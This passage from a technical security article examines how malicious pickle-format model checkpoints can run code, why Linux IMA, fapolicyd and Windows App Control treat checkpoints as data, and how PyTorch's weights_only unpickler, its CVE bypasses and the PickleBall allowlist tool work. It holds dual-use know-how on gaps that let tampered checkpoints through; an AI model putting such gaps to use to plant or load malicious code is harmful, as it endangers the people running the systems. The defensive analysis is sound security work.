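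Neither survey of pickle covers private clusters, where a training job may write a new checkpoint every few hours and never publish it. Outsiders can't count these files or see who has changed them. The ByteDance case became widely known about two months after the dismissal, through social media posts. Another company that discovers similar tampering may prefer to deal with it quietly. So the lack of confirmed attacks through private checkpoints is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen.

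## Why do integrity policies treat these files as data?

An organisation can record or check every program that runs on its cluster and still let a malicious checkpoint through. On Linux, the operating system's kernel enforces integrity policies, and it can detect only how a process uses a file. A process can execute the file as a program, map it into memory as executable code (the usual way to load a compiled library), or read its bytes, and a policy can have different rules for each use. A process that loads a checkpoint only reads it, so the rules for reading apply.

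The unpickler turns a pickle's bytes into function calls inside the Python process, where the kernel doesn't track them. When it reaches a REDUCE instruction, it calls a function whose machine code is already in memory or comes from an installed library, so the pickle adds no machine code for the kernel to check. `torch.load` can map a large checkpoint into memory instead of reading it piece by piece, but it doesn't mark that memory as executable, so the policy still treats the file as data.

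If a pickle starts another program, the kernel receives a request to execute a file, and a policy that refuses unknown programs may block the request. But a pickle can do a lot of harm without starting another program, by using Python's own functions to read files and open network connections.

To see how much the choice of policy matters, suppose someone runs `python train.py`, and the script loads three files: a pickle checkpoint `model.pt`, a Hydra file `config.yaml`, and `modeling_resnet.py`, which Transformers has copied into its module cache.

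### Linux IMA

IMA's built-in `tcb` policy takes its name from the trusted computing base, the parts of a system on which its security depends. The Linux kernel's guide to IMA policies lists the rules. Apart from those for kernel modules, firmware and the policy itself, they cover three kinds of access:

| Rule | What the kernel measures |
|---|---|
| `BPRM_CHECK` | Files that a process executes |
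| `MMAP_CHECK` | Files that a process maps as executable |
| `FILE_CHECK` | Files that a process opens for reading, but only if the process belongs to root, the administrator's account |

If an ordinary user runs the job, the kernel records the Python interpreter and PyTorch's compiled libraries, but none of the three files. It doesn't record `train.py` either, because Python only reads it. (If the user made the script executable and started it as `./train.py`, the kernel would record it under the first rule.) If root runs the same command, the kernel records the script and all three files.

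Whether a checkpoint enters the log depends on the account that reads it, not on the file's contents. Many containers run their jobs as root, so the kernel hashes every checkpoint they load unless the container system maps root to an ordinary account. However, the policy excludes tmpfs, an in-memory filesystem, so files there leave no record even when root reads them.

IMA's measurement records files but doesn't block them. Its built-in policy for blocking files, `appraise_tcb`, checks every file that root owns, regardless of who reads it. Python's system libraries usually belong to root. A researcher's checkpoints, settings and module cache usually belong to the researcher, in which case the policy ignores them.

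### fapolicyd and the type of a file

fapolicyd is a background service for Linux that permits or refuses access to files while programs run. Red Hat's project page gives the aims of its default policy, one of which is that any library or module in an interpreted language must be trusted. A trusted file is one in the service's database, which by default holds the files that the system's package manager installed and any that the administrator has added.

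An article from Red Hat explains that the Linux kernel raises a special event when a process opens a file in order to execute it. fapolicyd can therefore have separate rules for executing and for opening. According to Debian's *fapolicyd.rules*, a manual page, the service works through its rules from the top and applies the first that matches. Oracle's *Managing Policies* prints a typical set of 14, of which these four matter most here:

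| Rule | Process | File | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any trusted program that root runs | Any | Allow every kind of access |
| 10 | Any | Trusted code in a listed language | Allow opening |
| 11 | Any | Other code in a listed language | Refuse, and note it in the audit log |
| 14 | Any | Any | Allow opening |

The list of languages consists of MIME types, labels such as `text/x-perl` that identify a kind of file. Rule 14 applies only to files that no earlier rule matched.

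For an ordinary user, `model.pt` matches none of the first 13 rules. It isn't a compiled library or a program, the process isn't executing it, and its type isn't on the list of languages. Rule 14 then allows it. The same happens to `config.yaml`. The file `modeling_resnet.py` should stop at rule 11, because it is Python source and no package manager installed it.

"Should" is necessary because fapolicyd works out a file's type from its contents, and the answer for Python isn't always the one on the list:

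| File | MIME type | On the list of languages? |
|---|---|---|
| `model.pt`, a zip archive | `application/zip` | No |
| `config.yaml` | Usually `text/plain` | No |
| `modeling_resnet.py` | `text/x-python` or `text/x-script.python` | Only the first |
| The compiled copy of that module | `application/x-bytecode.python` | Yes |

The second label for Python comes from libmagic, the library behind the Unix `file` command. Debian's *python* (2024), the part of libmagic 5.46 that recognises Python files, uses `text/x-script.python` throughout for source code. *Python file misdetection* (Zoulas, 2022) shows that the project's maintainer got the same label from a short test script. fapolicyd corrects this with some detection rules of its own. A patch in the CentOS package adds one that gives `text/x-python` to files whose first line names Python as their interpreter. But a modeling file normally has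 no such line, since its author expects a library to import it.

If fapolicyd falls back on the newer libmagic label for that file, rule 11 doesn't match and rule 14 lets the file through. Whether this happens depends on the versions of both programs. Administrators who rely on rule 11 to block remote code can check by running `fapolicyd-cli --ftype` on one of the cached files.

Python saves a compiled copy of a module after first importing it, so that later imports are faster. Rule 11 prevents an ordinary user from opening that copy, but this is a less useful safeguard than it appears from the table, because Python loads the source file instead when it can't read the compiled copy.

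Type detection can also mistake data for code. Grubb (2020), in *Misidentified python script*, reported that `file` took a plain list of English words for a Python script, apparently because it included words such as "import" and "from". Grubb wrote fapolicyd, so this was a practical problem. A YAML file full of Python-like text could in principle be misidentified in the same way. fapolicyd has since gained more checks of its own. AlmaLinux's bug fix *Fix mime type for #!/usr/bin/sh* (2026) shows that version 1.4.3 looks for an interpreter line, then for the header of a compiled program, then for text that may be a script.

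None of these checks could identify a dangerous pickle. The libmagic rules for Python don't cover pickles, and they label every NumPy array file `application/x-numpy-data`, whether it holds numbers or pickled objects. An administrator could block malicious `.pt` files with a rule against `application/zip`, but the rule would also block harmless checkpoints and every other zip archive.

fapolicyd also has a stricter set of rules. According to Oracle's *About Policy Rules*, it prevents any program or library outside the trust database from running. One of its files, Debian's *71-known-python.rules*, restricts Python source and compiled modules to trusted ones. But the strict set ends with the same rule 14, as Debian's *README-rules* shows. That guide describes the last group of rules as "general open access to documents", so for fapolicyd a checkpoint is a document under either set.

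### Where rule 11 doesn't reach

Under rule 2 of fapolicyd's default rules, a root process may do anything with any file as long as the process's own program is trusted, as the system's copy of Python is. IMA's `tcb` policy, by contrast, records what root reads but not what ordinary users read. If a container runs as root, IMA may therefore log a hash of its remote code while fapolicyd, if it monitors the container's files at all, lets the code run.

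The fapolicyd service often won't monitor these files. By default, it watches only ext4, xfs and tmpfs filesystems, according to Debian's manual page for *fapolicyd.conf*. Clusters commonly keep home directories and checkpoints on network storage, which uses other filesystem types. The layered filesystems that containers use can also hide activity on the disks underneath unless the administrator changes a setting.

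The same manual warns that if administrators tell fapolicyd to ignore a data-only disk to save time, trusted interpreters and programs that load "data-driven modules" may still read files there and act on them. Before excluding the disk, administrators can run a command that searches it for risky files, including ZIP archives. This classifies `.pt` files more accurately than the default rules do, but the command would report nearly everything on a disk full of checkpoints.

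By default, fapolicyd does not check file integrity, so it treats any file in its trust database as trusted, even if someone has altered the file since it was added. Administrators can configure it to compare SHA-256 hashes.

Where rule 11 does work, it blocks strangers' models and also the Python packages that researchers install in their own directories. Each module in those packages stays blocked until an administrator adds it to the database or writes an exception. Oracle's first example of a custom rule is such an exception, which lets a trusted group run files in any listed language from `/home`. Transformers' module cache is also in the user's home directory by default, so a similar exception would allow remote code too.

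### Windows App Control

App Control for Business is a Windows feature that restricts a machine to approved software. Windows checks programs and compiled libraries itself, but it relies on interpreters to consult the policy for scripts.

Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell* explains that PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, calls a Windows function to check whether the machine enforces a policy and whether that policy allows a particular file. Microsoft's PowerShell documentation adds that scripts the policy trusts can use the full language, while others get a restricted version.

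Python doesn't ordinarily check files against the integrity policy. Once an administrator allows `python.exe`, the policy in effect allows everything that Python reads and runs, so none of the three files is checked, not even the modeling file.

| Policy and account | `model.pt` | `config.yaml` | `modeling_resnet.py` |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMA `tcb`, ordinary user | No record | No record | No record |
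| IMA `tcb`, root | Kernel records the hash | Kernel records the hash | Kernel records the hash |
| fapolicyd, ordinary user | Rule 14 allows it | Rule 14 allows it | Rule 11 refuses it if the type is `text/x-python` |
| fapolicyd, root with the system's Python | Rule 2 allows it | Rule 2 allows it | Rule 2 allows it |
| App Control, with Python allowed | No check | No check | No check |

The table assumes a local disk that both Linux systems monitor. Only one of its 15 cells shows a policy refusing a file, and it is the file that looks like a program to a human reader.

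Unlike Python source or pickle, a compiled library must be mapped as executable before Python can use it. When remote code includes such a library, IMA's `tcb` policy records it regardless of which user loads it, and fapolicyd's rule 8 stops ordinary users from loading it if it is untrusted. An attacker who uses only Python source or pickle avoids these rules.

### Hashing a 980 GB checkpoint

An administrator could simply tell IMA to measure every file that anyone reads. The IMA guide advises against it and recommends measuring only stable, well-known files that rarely change, such as programs, shared libraries and system configuration. It gives four reasons:

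- The security chip that protects the log is slow, so files that change often degrade performance.
- The log grows. Each record can take 300 bytes, and a system might have 5,000 records at boot and 100,000 later on. With files that keep changing, there could be millions.
- The remote verifier has to receive and process each new record.
- The verifier judges a file by comparing its hash with an approved list, and a file that changes often won't be on the list.

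The guide's examples of unsuitable files are logs and databases, but the reasons apply to training checkpoints as well. Take a model with 70 billion parameters. With a common training method, each parameter needs 14 bytes in the checkpoint: two for the weight that the model computes with, four for a more precise copy, and four each for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. That makes

70 billion × 14 bytes = 980 GB.

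At 2 GB per second, a plausible speed for one processor core, hashing 980 GB takes about eight minutes. IMA computes the hash when a process opens the file, so the job would wait that long before reading anything.

An eight-minute delay is inconvenient but not decisive, because large jobs usually split a checkpoint into many files. If 64 machines each load and hash one of 64 equal parts, each handles about 15 GB and finishes in under eight seconds. The log wouldn't overflow either. If the job saves every hour for 30 days and an evaluation machine reads every part of every checkpoint, IMA adds 46,080 records to that machine's log, or about 14 MB. The chip is slow to process each record, but file size hardly affects its speed.

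The fourth and most important reason is that nobody has a reference hash for a new checkpoint, because the job has just computed its weights. If someone adds a malicious call to the file, its hash changes from one unknown number to another, and a verifier can't work out the file's contents from the hash. The verifier has to accept unknown hashes for jobs to resume, so it would accept the altered file too.

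The training job could record a hash when it saves the checkpoint, which would reveal any later change to the file on shared storage. But if an attacker already controls the job, the hash will match a malicious file and the check will pass.

Even if the reference hash is correct, a match shows only that the file contains the expected bytes, not what those bytes do. After an attack, investigators who have found a malicious checkpoint can still search the log for its hash and list the machines that loaded it, provided that the policy covered those reads.

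### Weights that never change

Released weights suit the IMA guide's advice much better. The publisher finalizes the files once, and every user should have the same bytes, so one reference value works for all of them. The 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. The same processor core hashes that in 70 seconds, and IMA doesn't measure the file again unless it changes.

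Someone allegedly added noise to a shared text encoder at ByteDance. A restricted unpickler wouldn't have detected the change, but comparing the file's hash with that of the published file would have.

Linux can also spread out the work of hashing. fs-verity, a kernel feature for files that never change, stores a tree of hashes over a file's blocks. The top hash identifies the whole file, and the kernel verifies each block when a process reads it. According to the policy reference in the Linux kernel documentation (2008), IMA can use the top hash in place of its ordinary file hash. A similar feature, dm-verity, covers a whole disk volume.

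*Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, the Linux kernel documentation's design notes for a newer policy system, gives another advantage of checking each block as it arrives. A hostile storage device could supply the right contents while IMA computes the hash and different contents when the program reads the file again. With dm-verity, the second read fails. IMA's guide describes the same weakness in FUSE, which runs filesystems as ordinary programs, and IMA has an option that makes appraisal of files on such filesystems always fail.

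The design notes also explain why a policy can't just verify all reads in the way it verifies all programs. On a real machine, some reads have to go unverified, and their example is a program adding lines to a log file. A policy for reads therefore needs a selector, some way to pick out the files that matter. The designers had considered security labels, which an administrator attaches to files. IMA already supports these, so someone who had labelled a team's released models `model_weights_t` could write:

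```text
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=MAY_READ obj_type=model_weights_t
```

IMA would then record those files whichever user read them. The kernel can check a checkpoint once someone has labelled the file as one, but it can't identify an unlabelled pickle that a researcher has just downloaded.

### What counts as code?

IPE, the newer system, mainly decides which code may run, and it can require a particular fs-verity or dm-verity value. Its administrators' guide in the Linux kernel documentation, *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, lists the operations that a rule can cover. They include executing a program and loading firmware or kernel modules, but not an ordinary read. The design notes use a read rule in their examples, but the guide lists no such operation.

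According to the guide, IPE can't verify a script passed to an interpreter, because scripts are "merely text files that are read". This limitation applies to a `.py` file in the module cache, and also to pickles and YAML files, although the guide doesn't discuss them.

Before running a script, an interpreter on Linux can now check whether the kernel's policy would allow the file to be executed. It makes the system call `execveat` with the flag `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`, and the kernel returns the result without executing the file. The check can't help enforce policy on interpreters whose developers haven't added this call.

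The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) recommends that interpreters check all files that contain executable code "from the point of view of the interpreter". This clearly includes remote code, because a Python module is executable code.

The argument for including pickles starts from the same document, which bases the need for checks on the harm a malicious script could do. It contrasts Python on a server, which can make any system call and access any file, with JavaScript in a browser, which runs in a sandbox. A pickle loaded by an ordinary unpickler is like the Python script, because its calls have all the rights of the Python process.

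Part of the case against treating these files as code is that the document addresses script interpreters and the programs that load compiled libraries. Python also makes a distinction. Since version 3.8, it has had a function, `io.open_code`, for opening files whose contents it will run. The import system uses this function, but pickle doesn't, because `pickle.load` receives a file that the calling program has already opened. Python therefore treats a module as code and a pickle as input. This distinction reflects how the developers arranged the work, and a pickle can still call functions.

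Hydra is a harder case because the YAML parser reads a `_target_` only as a string, and there may be no single file to check by the time the application calls `instantiate`. The settings can combine several YAML files with changes from the command line. The kernel's document describes a setting for commands that don't come from a file, `SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE`, under which an interpreter should refuse script that a user supplies as an argument. A target on Hydra's command line closely resembles such an argument, but treating it as one would put a configuration library under rules meant for shells.

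Every configuration file also influences which functions run. If a model's JSON file sets the activation function to `gelu`, the library looks up that name and calls the matching function. Nobody would want the kernel to treat this file as a program. The library's developers wrote the list of activation functions, and the file only chooses among them, whereas an unrestricted `_target_` can name any function on the machine. The range of functions a file can name seems a better test of whether it is code than its format or MIME type.

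### What a strict check would break

If PyTorch's unpickler checked every checkpoint with `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`, and an administrator made the result binding with the `SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE` setting, almost every load would fail. `torch.save` creates files without execute permission, and many administrators forbid all execution on the disks that hold data.

They could grant that permission, but training jobs would still conflict with a more basic requirement. According to the kernel's documentation, these checks make sense only if the system prevents arbitrary code from running by other means, for example by allowing no file to be both writable and executable. A training job breaks such a rule when it crashes and then loads a checkpoint it wrote earlier.

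Signatures don't remove the conflict. IPE can require a valid signature on each file, but a job that saves a checkpoint every hour would need access to the signing key, directly or through a service that signs on request. Malicious code inside the job could then obtain signatures for its own files. IPE's guide says that IPE isn't meant to protect against attackers who have access to a signing certificate. It also says that IPE works best on devices with one fixed purpose, where the owner supplies all the software and settings. A research cluster doesn't fit that description, though a server that only runs released models might.

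Many pickles are never saved as files. Python programs use pickle to send objects between processes, and PyTorch can do so when it starts helper processes to load training data. `AT_EXECVE_CHECK` works on regular files, so it can't check bytes that arrive from another process. An unpickler that refused such bytes would break a lot of ordinary software, but accepting them would let unchecked pickles load.

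A milder version would log these files without blocking them. The kernel's documentation advises interpreters to make the call even when no policy is in force, and to ignore the result, so that administrators can see in the audit log which files a strict policy would affect. If an unpickler did the same, a team could learn which jobs still load pickles and from where. The log would not show which pickles are malicious, because legitimate PyTorch checkpoints also call functions when loaded.

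The kernel cannot determine from the file alone whether `model.pt` is code or data, because one loader runs it as a program and another reads it as something close to plain data. With `weights_only=True`, the file can call only the functions on PyTorch's list, so that list, rather than the operating system, determines what the file may do.

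## What did PyTorch's weights_only default fix?

Since version 2.6, PyTorch has used its restricted unpickler by default, so a plain `torch.load(file)` no longer calls whatever functions a checkpoint names. This protects even people who have never heard of pickle. However, researchers have found two serious flaws in the restricted unpickler, and some popular models don't load with it.

### From an option to a default

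PyTorch's developers added the `weights_only` option in version 1.13 (November 2022) and left it off by default. According to the commit message, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the change addresses pickle's security problem only "to some extent".

The early version of weights_only loading was too limited for many training checkpoints. In PyTorch 1.13.1, the import list in *_weights_only_unpickler.py* lacks BINFLOAT, the pickle instruction for decimal numbers. A checkpoint that recorded a learning rate of 0.01 would therefore have failed to load in this mode.

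From version 2.4, PyTorch warned users that the default would change. The new default reached the development builds in November 2024, and PyTorch (2025) announced the finished version 2.6 on 29 January 2025. (Kellas and colleagues date version 2.6 to November 2024, probably because of the development builds.)

In the developer announcement, mikaylagawarecki expected the change to "incrementally improve the safety" of `torch.load`. State dicts of ordinary tensors would load as before, but NumPy arrays, custom tensor types and whole models saved with `torch.save` would fail to load unless the user extended the list of permitted functions and classes.

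`torch.load` uses the restricted unpickler by default only if the program doesn't supply a different one through the `pickle_module` argument, according to PyTorch's notes on saving and loading. Older code that passes Python's own `pickle` module therefore still loads files without restrictions.

### What the restricted unpickler accepts

The restricted unpickler is a separate program, written in Python, that carries out a subset of pickle's instructions. In the version 2.6 source that Debian distributes, it accepts 34 of them and stops with an error at any other. Most of the 34 only handle plain data. It treats the riskier instructions like this:

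| Instruction | Ordinary unpickler | Restricted unpickler in version 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports the module if necessary and finds the named object | Looks up the name in the allowlist and imports nothing |
| STACK_GLOBAL | The same | Stops with an error |
| REDUCE | Calls any callable | Calls only callables on the allowlist |
| NEWOBJ | Creates an instance of any class | Creates instances only of classes on the allowlist |
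| BUILD | Restores the state of any object | Restores only tensors, parameters, ordered dictionaries and other types on the allowlist |
| APPEND | Adds an item to any object that supports it | Adds items only to lists |
| SETITEM | Stores a value in any object that supports it | The same |

The allowlist is a Python dictionary that maps names to objects PyTorch has already loaded. If a pickle refers to anything else, the unpickler rejects it before importing its module, so the module's code doesn't run either.

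GLOBAL checks the name, but a callable can also reach the stack in other ways, for example as the result of an earlier call, so REDUCE has its own check.

Most of the allowlist consists of PyTorch's own types: tensors, storages, number types, devices and shapes. It also includes 12 functions for rebuilding different types of tensor, and a few items from Python's standard library, such as `OrderedDict`, `set` and the function that older pickles use to encode bytes. The developers allowed a PyTorch function that rebuilds tensors from NumPy data, but left out NumPy's own functions because, according to a comment in the source, they "don't have control over the numpy functions".

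### The `print` example

Suppose someone saves the `Greeting` object from the earlier example with `torch.save(Greeting(), "greeting.pt")`. The file is in `torch.save`'s usual version 2 format, so it names `print` in a GLOBAL instruction. When a user calls `torch.load("greeting.pt")` in version 2.6, the unpickler looks for `builtins.print` in the allowlist, doesn't find it and reports:

```text
Unsupported global: GLOBAL builtins.print was not an allowed global by default.
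```

Nothing appears on the screen except the error, because the unpickler never reaches REDUCE.

The pickle traced earlier, which Python's `pickle.dumps` wrote, fails even sooner. It uses a newer version of the format, and the restricted unpickler stops at FRAME, a bookkeeping instruction near the start. A harmless file in the newer format would fail the same way.

The full error message gives the user two ways to load the file anyway. One is to set `weights_only=False`, which the message warns can lead to arbitrary code execution. The other is to add the refused function to the allowlist:

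```python
with torch.serialization.safe_globals([print]):
    torch.load("greeting.pt")
```

This prints "hello". The message recommends both steps only for people who trust the file or the function, but it also shows the code that removes the protection to someone whose model has just failed to load.

`safe_globals` extends the allowlist only inside its `with` block. `add_safe_globals` extends it for the rest of the program, including calls to `torch.load` in other libraries. Once a class is on the allowlist, the person who writes the file can use REDUCE to call it with any arguments and BUILD to pass any state to its `__setstate__` method. Hydra's allowlist also lets the person who writes the file choose the arguments.

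The developers also included a denylist of four modules that give access to the operating system and the interpreter (`os`, `posix`, `nt` and `sys`). Functions from these modules stay blocked even if the user permits them. `builtins` isn't on the list, which is why the example works.

Before loading a file, a user can call `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint`, which reads the pickle without executing it and lists the names that aren't on the allowlist. According to PyTorch's notes, the function can miss types that a pickle creates while loading, such as some of NumPy's number types.

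Two environment variables change the setting for programs that a user can't easily edit:

| Variable, set to `1` | Effect |
|---|---|
| `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` | Turns the restricted unpickler on for every call to `torch.load`, even those with `weights_only=False` |
| `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` | Turns it off, but only for calls that don't set `weights_only` themselves |

Debian's version of `torch.load` reports an error if someone sets both `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` and `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`. It recognizes only the values `1`, `y`, `yes` and `true`, and the letters must be lowercase. An administrator who sets `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to `True`, as one would in Python, gets no error, and programs that pass `weights_only=False` remain unprotected.

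### A way around the unpickler

Until version 2.6, `torch.load` accepted TorchScript files even with `weights_only=True`, and these files never reached the restricted unpickler. TorchScript is a PyTorch format that stores a model's program along with its weights, and PyTorch runs the program in a separate engine. Zhou and Song (2025) discovered the gap and described it in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, a talk at the DEF CON security conference. They also found several flaws in the engine and used them to run code of their choice.

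The allowlist itself worked as intended, but when `torch.load` recognised a zip archive as TorchScript, it passed the file to `torch.jit.load` without the `weights_only` setting. Someone could therefore bypass the setting by supplying a TorchScript file. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates this flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1 as affected.

In version 2.6, `torch.load` rejects both TorchScript archives and the old tar layout, which contains several pickles, when `weights_only` is on. The finders' account shows that they used the TorchScript route, though descriptions of the fix sometimes mention only the tar layout. The distinction matters to anyone who patches an older version instead of updating. Fedora's patch for version 2.5.1, prepared in December 2025, blocks only tar files, so by itself it would not block the TorchScript route.

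The flaw also undid fixes in other projects, such as vLLM, whose developers had responded to an earlier report of code execution by adding `weights_only=True` to their calls to `torch.load`. In a follow-up advisory, which appears in Corgea's *CVE-2025-24357*, they explained that this did not solve the problem with older versions of PyTorch. A reviewer who finds `weights_only=True` in a program's source must therefore also check which version of PyTorch the program uses.

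In the forum thread *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user who couldn't update described trying to copy ten separate changes into the older version. Someone replied that the CVE matters only to people who load untrusted models, which they shouldn't do anyway. That advice is sound for strangers' models, but `weights_only` is mainly meant to protect people whose trust turns out to be misplaced, for example because someone has altered a checkpoint on shared storage.

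### Memory corruption

The second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, was in the restricted unpickler itself. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) credits Zhou with this discovery too, and lists two missing checks:

- The unpickler applied SETITEM to objects other than dictionaries. The developers had limited APPEND to lists, but the version 2.6 source has no such limit for SETITEM.
- The unpickler did not check that the size a checkpoint gave for a storage matched the data in the archive.

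The label for `conv1.weight` gives its storage as 450 numbers, and PyTorch's low-level code relies on that size to know where the block of memory ends. If the size is too high, the code may read or write past the end, into memory the program uses for something else. Programmers call this memory corruption. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), a malicious checkpoint could use the flaw to corrupt memory and "potentially lead to arbitrary code execution".

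A pickle that calls `print` has to contain that name, so an allowlist can refuse it and a person can find it in a listing of the instructions. But a file that corrupts memory may contain only permitted names and instructions, so no change to the allowlist would stop it. The developers have to find and fix the faulty code.

Memory corruption is usually harder to exploit than a call to a Python function, which works the same way on any machine that has the function. The effect of overwriting memory often depends on the exact software versions and on what is stored nearby, and a failed attempt may only crash the job. OSV still rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. The TorchScript flaw's 9.3 comes from a different version of the scoring system, so the small gap between the two scores means little.

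PyTorch (2026) released version 2.10, which contains the fix, on 21 January, six days before the CVE appeared. But Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still lists the PyTorch packages in bookworm and trixie as vulnerable, and rates the issue as minor.

PyTorch's developers had already documented this limitation in October 2025. They wrote in their notes on `weights_only` that it doesn't protect against denial of service, such as a file that makes the program run out of memory. They added that they try to prevent memory corruption during loading, but that it "might still be possible".

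According to the notes, a file can also load correctly and cause trouble later. Their example is a sparse tensor, which saves space by storing only its nonzero values and their positions. If a program builds one from positions in a malicious file, a false position can make the program read or write outside the tensor's memory. `torch.load` now checks the positions in any sparse tensor that it loads itself, but it can't check one that the user's own code builds after loading. According to PyTorch's current manual page, *torch.load*, the check can be slow for large checkpoints because PyTorch has to examine every stored value.

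Zhou and Song write that PyTorch's official documentation used to describe `weights_only=True` as safe. The current page lists the restricted unpickler as the default and still includes the warning "Never load data from an untrusted source."

### Models that the default refuses

The restricted unpickler also rejects harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked the 1,500 most popular of the 4,553 repositories in their survey that offered a model only as a pickle. They used fickling to list the callables in each file without loading it, then compared them with PyTorch's default allowlist. Files from 74 repositories failed to download or couldn't be analysed. In 219 of the remaining 1,426 repositories (15.4%), at least one model needed a callable outside the list. These 219 repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month.

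The 15.4% figure may overstate or understate how often users run into trouble. A repository counted if just one of its files was refused, even if nobody needs that file to run the model, as with a record of training settings. But comparing names would miss files that the unpickler refuses for another reason, such as an unsupported instruction.

Only 36 callables caused all these refusals, and many of them came from large libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. This suggests the developers could make many more models loadable by reviewing a fairly small number of functions and classes. But they would then have to vouch for other projects' code, and they had left out NumPy's functions to avoid doing that.

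In a second test, Kellas and colleagues tried to load 252 benign models from 16 libraries. The restricted unpickler loaded 157, or 62.3%. All 95 failures came from four libraries, and it couldn't load a single model from any of them:

| Library | Purpose | Models refused |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | Finding objects in pictures | 51 of 51 |
| flair | Analysing text | 18 of 18 |
| PyAnnote | Processing recorded speech | 14 of 14 |
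| YOLOv5 | Finding objects in pictures | 12 of 12 |

It loaded every model from the other 12. The researchers had chosen libraries that define their own model classes, so 62.3% isn't an estimate for Hugging Face as a whole. But the result does show developers that if their library saves its own Python objects in its models, the new default may break all of them at once.

### Libraries that turn it off

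A library's developers can override PyTorch's default by passing `weights_only=False` in their own loading function, as flair's developers did. A user who calls flair's `SequenceTagger.load` never sees the setting. Kellas and colleagues attribute such decisions to convenience and to pressure from users whose models have stopped loading.

PyTorch's own advice sometimes leads to the same result. Its notes recommend `weights_only=False` for an old checkpoint that contains a whole model. Two of the seven examples on the current `torch.load` page also use that setting, with a comment that it can be unsafe. One of them loads a tensor from a buffer in memory, although a plain tensor in a buffer doesn't need an unrestricted loader.

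PyTorch's internal function `torch.storage._load_from_bytes` also appears to load data without the restriction. It rebuilds the storage of tensors saved with Python's ordinary `pickle` instead of `torch.save`. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* describes a function in Megatron Core, an NVIDIA library for training large models, as a "safe version (weights_only=True)" of the PyTorch function, which implies that PyTorch's own version doesn't set `weights_only=True`.

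`_load_from_bytes` isn't on the default allowlist in version 2.6, so a checkpoint can't call it through the restricted unpickler. But a user who saw its name in an error message might reasonably assume that a PyTorch function for loading storages is safe to allow. If it does load without restrictions, adding it to the allowlist would let a checkpoint pass a second pickle to an ordinary unpickler.

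Megatron Core's approach is more careful. It registers its own classes with PyTorch's allowlist and uses a separate restricted unpickler for the extra checkpoint data that goes with 8-bit numbers. That unpickler permits only plain Python containers, numbers, and the parts PyTorch needs to rebuild a tensor.

Other projects are now turning the restriction on in older code. The 2026 change *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* updated two scripts in onnxruntime, a program for running models, to prefer `weights_only=True`, including one that resumes a training run from a checkpoint. A script that never sets the option gets no protection on PyTorch 2.5 or earlier, so setting it explicitly still helps people who haven't updated.

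An administrator can set `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to override a library such as flair. The library's models then fail to load until someone permits the callables they need. PyTorch lets users permit specific callables, but they have to decide for themselves which ones are safe.

### A separate policy for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to decide automatically which callables a pickle may use. PyTorch has one allowlist for all models, while PickleBall makes a separate one for each library by analysing the library's source code. The idea is that a benign pickle should need only the callables that rebuild the library's model and the objects inside it. Functions that run operating-system commands aren't needed for that, so they shouldn't be on the list.

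Someone who wants to load a flair text tagger first gives PickleBall flair's source code and the name of the model's class. PickleBall then works through a queue of classes, starting with that one:

1. It takes the next class from the queue and checks whether the class has a `__reduce__` method.
2. If so, it permits pickles to import and call the function that `__reduce__` returns. It adds the types of the function's arguments, and of any saved state, to the queue.
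3. If not, it permits pickles to import the class and create instances of it. It adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
4. It repeats these steps until the queue is empty. No class enters the queue twice, so the process always ends.

PickleBall produces one list of callables that a pickle may import and a much shorter list of those it may call with REDUCE. PyTorch's allowlist doesn't make this distinction. For flair, PickleBall permits 1,186 imports but only 62 calls. The flair models in the test used 34 imports and six calls, so the policy is still broader than they need.

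When PickleBall encounters a name outside the import list while loading a file, it puts an inert placeholder on the stack and raises an error only if something later uses it. This helps with models that contain leftover training records, such as optimizer state or an output file path. Twelve of the flair models had parts that needed callables PickleBall had missed, but the models still loaded because nothing used those parts.

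PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 benign models (79.8%), compared with 157 for PyTorch's restricted unpickler:

| Library | Models | PyTorch's restricted unpickler | PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

The researchers counted a load as successful only if the model also gave the same answer as when loaded with an ordinary unpickler. For the four libraries whose models loaded with placeholders, they also ran larger test sets and found no differences.

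In 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, a YOLO model used inconsistent names for its classes. For example, PickleBall permitted `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, but the same class appeared in the file as `models.common.Conv`, so the allowlist blocked a harmless model. Hydra had the opposite problem, because a file could get past its denylist by using a second name for a function. The two MeloTTS models failed because the library opened another pickle while the model was running, and that pickle needed a callable the policy didn't allow.

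Both PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted unpickler blocked all 84 malicious models in the test. This is good evidence that they stop the attacks found so far, which mostly call obviously dangerous functions. It is weaker evidence that they would stop an attacker who knows about the policy and designs a file to work within it. PickleBall limits which functions a pickle can call, but the pickle can still call permitted functions with unusual arguments or in an unexpected order. Kellas and colleagues know of no attack that does this, and leave open whether one is possible against either tool. Their guarantee also covers only calls to Python functions, not memory corruption.

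PickleBall increases unpickling time by an average of 2.6%, with a median increase of 0.42 milliseconds, compared with the unpickler written in Python. Python normally uses a faster one written in C, so switching to PickleBall would slow unpickling by more than that. Generating a policy took 9 to 30 seconds on a laptop, and a library's developers would need to do it only when their code changes.

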